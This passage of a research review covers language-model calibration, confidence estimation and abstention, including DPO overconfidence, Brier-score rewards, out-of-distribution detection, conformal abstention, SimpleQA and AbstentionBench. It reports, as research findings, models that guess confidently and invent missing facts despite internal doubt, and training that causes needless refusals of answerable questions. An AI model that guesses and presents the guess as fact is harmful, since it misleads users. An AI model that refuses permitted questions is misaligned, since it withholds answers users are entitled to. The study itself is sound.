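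The ECE rose by 24 to 36 percentage points. Lower accuracy raises the ECE of an overconfident model, but accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, so most of the increase came from higher confidence.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss that DPO minimises. Let m measure how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 when m is 2 and 0.018 when m is 4. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by increasing m. The log loss in pre-training, by contrast, is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence of a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the networks that supply the reward often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

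Over ten passes through the preference data, DPO raised the ECE of a Mistral model from 28.2% to 41.0% and lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 42.9%. Huang and colleagues then capped m, with a lower cap for questions where the original model was uncertain. Accuracy stayed at 47.6%, and the ECE still rose, but only to 36.3%.

They also report that post-training makes confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which a temperature cannot easily repair. They sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and for 68% of these errors, all ten samples repeated the same error. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. The 0.51 is unlikely to hold generally, because Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 across six models that were also post-trained.

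### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Some kinds of post-training improve ranking. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from one post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it further on the same maths problems in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitates correct solutions written by a stronger model.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model earns a reward when its final answer is right.
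- **On-policy distillation.** The model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

Li and colleagues use the term "calibration", but they tested ranking. Their confidence score is higher when next-token probability is concentrated on fewer options. They tested whether the score before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. Using the score after reasoning, they compared a majority vote among all the sampled solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems.

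| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy: all solutions vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the worst confidence estimates before reasoning, much worse than guessing, and the most useful ones afterwards. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at first, and differed only once the model had committed to an approach. After distillation the pattern reversed, and late in the text confidence was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

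Li and colleagues cut off solutions mid-reasoning when confidence in them dropped too low. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning benefited most clearly. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% while it used 30% of the tokens.

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain from confident voting, from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025, amounts to about three problems. The gain on a set of 500 problems was smaller, from 83.2% to 86.7%. Every version started from a post-trained model, so the study also cannot show what the original post-training changed.

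### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards for correct answers cause overconfidence, developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state its confidence q. They added the Brier score to the usual reward:

reward = x − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

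p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating q = p, which earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss does not work here, although it is a proper score, because a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Under the Brier reward, the first answer earns 0.25 on average and the second earns 0.

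Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
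|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model to predict correctness | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated before any reinforcement learning. This does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory concerns the probabilities of sampled answers, not the percentages a model writes. With the ordinary reward, the ECE equals the error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, and the AUROC is 0.50, exactly the figures a model would produce by stating 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 53% to 37%, but only because the model got more answers right. The Brier reward removed nearly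 all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Supervised fine-tuning can also repair a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 3.4% and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning on the same data left the ECE at 13.5% and the AUROC at 0.809. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the log loss. But the models practised self-evaluation on the same tasks used to test them, so the result does not show that the repair carries over to new tasks.

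A user who wants to know whether a problem is worth attempting needs the confidence estimate before the reasoning starts. Estimates given this early are harder to train, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports that they can collapse to a few values early in training. Its method first teaches the model to give estimates in a set format, then rewards the estimates given before reasoning over groups of answers and the later ones answer by answer. This gave a better trade-off than the competing methods, including the Brier reward, with a 7-billion-parameter model, but its advantage was less clear with a 30-billion-parameter model.

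### Is post-training a kind of dataset shift?

Unlike dataset shift, which changes the questions, post-training changes the model. It damaged calibration on questions that the base model had handled with good calibration, both for GPT-4 on MMLU and for the five pairs of models that Huang and colleagues tested. Anthropic's fix, a single temperature, worked on three tests, whereas under dataset shift a temperature fitted to one dataset had often been wrong for another.

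Part of the change comes from the input, because developers wrap each question to a post-trained model in a chat format that base models do not use. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as their base versions. The base version of Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors, while the post-trained version made 108 with the plain prompt and 637 with the chat format. Across the three models, the change in weights alone multiplied confident errors by 4 to 14, and the chat format multiplied them again by 2 to 6.

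Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The multipliers for Mistral and Qwen make that reasonable, but Llama's multipliers for the weights and the format are about equal, and in all three models the format added nearly half or more of the extra errors. The format may matter partly because it marks text as the model's own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

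Developers train the model on the chat format, however, so it is not an unfamiliar input in the usual sense. Post-training is better understood as a separate cause of miscalibration, and dataset shift can add to it. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the training loss and the resemblance between questions and training data as separate conditions for calibration, and they would expect even base models to be miscalibrated on questions built around popular misconceptions. Damani and colleagues' experiment separates the two causes most clearly. Their Brier reward corrected the incentive to be overconfident, but the model's ECE on the six unfamiliar datasets was still seven times its ECE on HotpotQA.

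## 2023–2026: What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Damani and colleagues' model was badly calibrated on datasets that were unfamiliar only in the sense that it had not been trained on them during reinforcement learning. Its pre-training text had probably covered much of their subject matter. This ambiguity rarely arises with classifiers, because their training data are a fixed, labelled collection and their developers can check whether a new input resembles it. A language model's training text covers most subjects, and its developer often keeps the contents secret.

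*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work on images in defining an unfamiliar input as one that fits none of the labels in the training set. For example, a chatbot trained to recognise ten kinds of banking request should flag an eleventh. Lang and colleagues add that large language models still need such detection because their knowledge stops at a cut-off date. But the cut-off date often doesn't determine whether a question is unfamiliar to a model, which may lack many older facts and can often answer a question written yesterday.

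Some researchers kept the definition of "unfamiliar" used for classifiers and applied it to language models with a single task. Others redefined it as whatever the model has not learned.

### Detecting foreign texts

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They treated one set of texts as familiar and measured how well different scores separated it from unfamiliar texts. In the easier tests, the unfamiliar texts came from unrelated datasets. When the familiar texts were film reviews, for example, the unfamiliar ones included the question "Who was the first American in space?" In the harder tests, all the texts were requests to a bank or a travel service, and half of the request types counted as unfamiliar.

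The table compares the highest softmax probability over the task's labels with cosine distance, which is based on the angle between the model's internal vectors for a new text and for familiar ones. The figures are AUROCs measured without fine-tuning.

| Familiar texts | Foreign texts | Softmax: 7 billion | 65 billion | Cosine distance: 7 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Other datasets | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
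| Newsgroup posts | Other datasets | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the types of banking request | The other half | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Half the types of travel request | The other half | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's vectors spreading out in all directions. BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so the angles between them carry less information. Fine-tuning on the familiar texts significantly improved results on the harder tests.

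Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high S means that fine-tuning made x less likely, so x is probably foreign. Suppose that fine-tuning on legal documents raises the probability of a contract clause from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁷ and lowers the probability of a recipe from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²⁶. The fine-tuned model still gives the recipe the higher probability, but S is 10 for the recipe and 0.001 for the clause.

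When newsgroup posts were the familiar texts and film-review sentences the unfamiliar ones, the plain probability from Llama 2 nearly always ranked the two the wrong way round (AUROC 0.008), probably because the sentences are much shorter. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.00.

Short questions contain too little text for this comparison, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer first and scored the question and answer together. One example is MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths problems. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated what share of the 50 states have one and gave 30 as its final answer.

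Near-perfect scores on these tests show that a model's internal activity and probabilities can be used to identify which collection a text came from, but they don't show whether the model can answer a question. LLaMA could probably name the first American in space, for example, and Kamath and colleagues had found that refusing every out-of-distribution question loses many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes it necessary to reconsider what "in-distribution" means.

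### Unfamiliar as what the model has not learned

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured a question's unfamiliarity by how poorly the base model answered it. For each trivia question, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU questions, they used the negative log of the probability the base model gave the correct letter. Their test questions came from the same collections as their fine-tuning questions, so there was no shift by the classifier definition.

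They proposed an explanation for what models do with unfamiliar questions. During fine-tuning, a model can learn to answer a familiar question by drawing on what it learned in pre-training. For an unfamiliar question it has nothing to draw on, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which kind of response usually goes with such questions. Kang and colleagues call this the "blind guess":

P_unf = the single distribution P that minimises Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

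where sᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for example i. With the log loss, the best blind guess gives each response the frequency it has among the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters several times and changed only the labels.

| Test | Labels on unfamiliar examples | Responses as test questions become less familiar |
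|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Probabilities approach 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | Half B, half C | Probabilities approach 50% for B and 50% for C |
| Trivia | The correct answers | More wrong answers |
| Trivia | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Trivia | As many "I don't know" labels, but spread over familiar and unfamiliar examples | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

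The last two rows used the same number of "I don't know" labels, so the difference between them shows that the labels have to be on the right questions. The second row also shows how fine-tuning can damage calibration. If the correct letters on unfamiliar questions are evenly spread, a model that gives 50% to B and 50% to C will be right only a quarter of the time.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A correct answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3, so a model with probability p of being right had an expected reward of 5p − 3 for answering. In one version, abstaining also earned −3, so answering was never worse than abstaining. In the other, abstaining earned 0, so answering was better only if p was above 0.6, as in Chow's rule. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first reward guessed at random, while those trained with the second abstained.

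Reward models behaved similarly. When Kang and colleagues trained one on unfamiliar examples that were all correct, it rated unfamiliar statements as correct, whether or not they were true. Such a reward model would reward a language model for inventing facts. The researchers therefore trained reward models that avoid giving high ratings to unfamiliar material, and the language models trained with them wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

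Earlier researchers had seen ordinary networks drift towards a constant prediction on inputs unlike their training data. That constant reflects the whole training set, whereas Llama 2's depended on a particular part of its fine-tuning data. The experiments used one fairly small model. Their measure of unfamiliarity requires the correct answer, so a deployed system cannot calculate it for a new question.

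### Known and unknown names

A deployed system could use an internal signal instead. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a small number of directions that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

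Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One "known" direction was active for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one "unknown" direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". For the titles of 283 songs released after the training cut-off, the "unknown" directions were more active and the "known" ones less active, as expected.

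Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these directions in the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. They had found the directions in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

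Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report related findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more interpretable copy of the model, traced how the copy's features influence one another, and checked the results by strengthening or weakening features in the original. Chris Olah, a co-author, had also worked on Anthropic's 2022 study of self-knowledge.

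In Claude, a chat prompt activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the "known answer" features, so Claude apologises and says it has no record of such a person. When researchers strengthened these features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

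A familiar name can cause a false answer in the same way. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the team suppressed these features, Claude eventually declined to answer. The features seem to respond to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model can recall the particular fact.

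The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and changes had to be large to affect the output. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so the team thinks it has found only part of the mechanism.

A model's internal signal that a question is unanswerable can also be too weak to change its response. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Just before the first word of the response, they compared the highest score for a token that begins an answer with the highest score for one that begins an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the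 unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that push towards abstaining tend to act in later layers than those that push towards answering, and are often too weak to outweigh them. A small classifier that read these parts separately decided whether to answer 12 percentage points more accurately. However, these questions were unanswerable for anyone, so the result may not apply to facts that a particular model lacks.

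### Moving confidence to new questions

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a confidence measure fitted to one set of questions also works on another. P(IK) trained only on trivia had largely failed on other kinds of questions.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, fitted two rules on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers. One rule used the model's P(True), rescaled on 500 trivia questions. The other used a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right.

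The system answered only if the estimated probability exceeded a threshold τ of 0.65 or 0.85. A correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned nothing, so

average score = share answered × (accuracy of those answers − τ).

| | TriviaQA: P(True) | Selector | Natural Questions: P(True) | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.787 |
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.172 |
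| Share answered | 20.2% | 30.9% | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Error on those answered | 23.0% | 14.5% | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| Average score | 0.024 | 0.042 | −0.031 | −0.012 |

On Natural Questions, both rules scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers. The selector's ranking was still fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly higher than that of P(True) on TriviaQA, where P(True) earned a positive score. The selector's probabilities were less reliable. At the threshold of 0.65, only 54% of its answers to Natural Questions were right.

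Part of the problem was that the grading required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong, 19 of them on Natural Questions. Correcting these labels raised the selector's score on that dataset to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

Zollo and colleagues similarly fitted their agreement-based confidence on one maths or question-answering dataset and tested it on another. The table gives the expected calibration error.

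| Source of confidence | Maths: same dataset | Different dataset | Questions: same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 10.2% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Token probability, corrected by agreement | 4.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Score learned from internal activity, then corrected | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Agreement among 100 new samples | 3.7% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% |

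The two corrected measures lost much of their advantage on a new dataset, and on maths the corrected token probability became worse than the uncorrected one. Taking 100 new samples for each question worked about equally well in both cases, because that measure doesn't depend on earlier questions, but it takes a hundred times as much computation.

The learned score did better when only the language changed. Zollo and colleagues fitted it on maths problems in some languages and tested it on others, for example Romance against non-Romance languages. Its error was 7.6%, compared with 13.5% for uncorrected token probabilities.

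### Conformal abstention

Terven and colleagues' rules came with no guarantee. Conformal abstention provides one by choosing the threshold from the ranks of past scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Collect some questions with known answers, say 99. Let the model answer them and calculate an uncertainty score for each answer, such as its perplexity.
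2. Decide what share of questions the system should answer, say 60%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 60th as the threshold.
3. Answer a new question if its score is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise write "I don't know".

If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 60% chance of landing in the first 60. The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. It holds whether or not the model's probabilities are correct.

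A similar argument gives a lower limit on accuracy. Suppose the model got 49 of the 99 questions right, and 45 of those have scores within the threshold. If the model would get a new question right, the chance that the system answers it is at least 45/50, or 90%. The chance that it answers any new question is at most 61%. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered) ≥ 0.90 × 0.495 / 0.61 = 0.73.

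At least 73% of the answers the system gives should be right, compared with 49% if it answered everything. This calculation treats the sample's 49.5% accuracy as exact, although it is an estimate. In tests on six datasets, Xu and colleagues' system was right on an average of 75% of the questions it answered.

They contrast this with an earlier method from 2024 by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the chance, over all questions, that the system gives a wrong answer. If a system answers a fifth of all questions and gets half of those wrong, that chance is only 10%, but half of the answers a user receives are wrong.

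Neither limit holds if the questions change, and neither does Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee. If the 99 questions were about famous people and users then ask about obscure people, the model may write equally fluent answers. The system would then still answer 60% of the time, but far fewer of its answers would be right.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing only the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights, which engineers often reduce to save memory. Either change can alter the distribution of scores, so testing with the same settings throughout substantially overstates how reliable the system will be in use.

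### Certified abstention under shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, counted how often such guarantees fail. Their models choose from a list of options, as in routing customer messages. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate, using the original tasks and two additional datasets. They tested three trained versions of each model on nine kinds of shift, including new subjects, new mixtures of labels, requests that fit no option and reworded options, for a total of 27 tests per model.

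| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: share answered | Average error | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: share answered | Average error | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. The number probably matters because a confidence of 50% means something different with 4 options than with 77. Conformal prediction sets include enough options to contain the right one with a chosen probability, and here the system answered only if the set had a single option. This method does not limit the error rate of the answers given, so its poor result is less surprising.

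Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts not seen in advance. The most cautious rule they tried, which applied the stricter of two thresholds everywhere, still exceeded 10% in two or three of the 27 tests. With a target of 5%, most thresholds set on the original tasks alone made the system abstain on everything.

They also found that distance from the original data, the classic sign of an unfamiliar input, predicted mistakes about as well as guessing when used alone, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Some requests unlike that data were easy, while some knowledge questions that resembled it still got confident wrong answers.

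## 2023–2026: Grading language models for admitting ignorance

Most of the thresholds in the previous section were separate from the language model and determined whether to show an answer it had written. From 2023, researchers also trained models to admit ignorance themselves, and gave that reply its own grade in tests.

### Training a model to express doubt

Like Kang and colleagues, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, traced some false answers to fine-tuning on questions that the base model cannot answer. Their alternative has four steps:

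1. Ask the base model every question in the fine-tuning set once.
2. Sort the questions by whether its answer matches the reference answer.
3. Keep the reference answers, but add "I am sure" to the questions the model got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result with the usual log loss.

They tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and held back half the subject areas of each dataset to see whether the skill carried over to them. Their measure, average precision, is the accuracy of the answers above a confidence threshold, averaged over many thresholds. It rises when a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and also when the model gets more answers right.

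| Test questions | Size (billions of parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, same subjects | 7 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| | 13 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Facts, new subjects | 7 | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| | 13 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 7 | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| | 13 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 7 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| | 13 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the gains were small except in the 13-billion-parameter model. After R-Tuning, that model refused 96% to 98% of unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning.

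Zhang and colleagues drew directly on the classifier research, citing Guo and colleagues and Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues and using expected calibration error. However, they calculated accuracy only on the questions their model chose to answer, and compared it with other models' accuracy on all questions. A model can score well on this comparison by refusing many questions.

### Needless refusals

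Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite measurements by Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues of the accuracy lost when a model is trained to admit ignorance. After training that replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had been wrong, accuracy over all questions fell by more than a third, from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions.

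Zhu and colleagues found two reasons. One is that questions the model represents almost identically can get opposite labels. For example, a model may know the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour, so training it to refuse the second question also pushes it to refuse the first.

The other reason is that fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, while the "I don't know" labels describe the model before training. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it already answered well. Among the MMLU questions where the model had given the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose on 69%. Their method therefore includes a similar trial run and drops the "unknown" questions on which the model improves. From the rest, it picks the questions on which the model is least certain. They report that this reduced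 needless refusals.

Even so, losing a third of the right answers could be worthwhile if the refusals also removed enough wrong ones. Judging that requires a score that weighs right answers, wrong answers and refusals against one another.

### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers, including the one about *To Serve and Protect* from the first section. Wei and colleagues described the test as measuring whether models "know what they know". Jason Wei had co-written the self-consistency paper, and his OpenAI co-author John Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

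Another language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model being tested should answer as many questions correctly as it can and skip those it isn't confident about. Scores are low because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models got wrong. The table gives results per 100 questions, and its last three columns are calculated from the published grades.

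| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Selective risk | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 53% | −5 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | 61% | −23 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 56% | −7 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 79% | −15 | −171 |

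Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions that a model got right, which is 100% minus the selective risk. Each row therefore gives one point on a model's risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the share of questions the model attempted.

The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n are missing, it is

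F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Adam Kalai, another OpenAI researcher, pointed out a loophole in the F-score, which a model can always improve by guessing when its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is actually lower, at about half the F-score, so GPT-4o would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues therefore suggested a different score: one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and minus p points for an incorrect answer. The choice of p changes the ranking. GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a penalty of 1 puts Claude well ahead. With a penalty of 9, a model needs to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. No model came close to that accuracy, so a program that refused every question would have outscored them all with a zero.

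"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" compared two measures of a model's confidence. When asked for a percentage, every model overstated its chance of being right. When each question was asked 100 times, answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, the percentage of times it gave an answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

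Even with a fixed set of grades, graders need a rule for hedged replies. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, the grader marks a wrong suggestion as incorrect even if the model adds that it is unsure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version, grades a reply as not attempted if it offers several candidates without settling on one. A model can therefore lose points for the same reply on one version but not on the other.

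### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

SimpleQA's questions all have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that can't be answered definitely. Some depend on a false premise, some have no known answer and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, someone might write that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give the dog, without stating the dog's weight.

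The test combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For three of them, the researchers took existing maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the researchers also checked for this and found that most models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

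Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. Two models that other developers had fine-tuned to reason at length also abstained less than the models they started from, by 24% on average, even on maths, where the extra training had improved their accuracy. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy further but did not help abstention, and on one dataset made it worse.

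The models often invented the missing information. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, but the models still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall for both kinds of model.

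These results concern flawed questions. Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 that learning to reject unanswerable questions did not help a model avoid its own mistakes, so a model could do well on AbstentionBench and still guess on SimpleQA.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues gave a general explanation for such guessing, with one part for pre-training and another for post-training.

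Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many birthdays the text leaves out with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It guesses because it is trained to write what the text would probably say, and text about a birthday usually gives a date. A program can avoid false answers entirely by looking up a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others.

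Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and outscore one that always abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this kind of grading and gave no credit for abstaining, including Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration error separately. They argued that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not help much as long as developers compete on the others.

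### The penalty is Chow's rule

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for existing tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t,

and since the term pt appears on both sides with the same sign, it cancels and leaves p > t. Answering is worthwhile exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The table shows what an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth.

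| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 80% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

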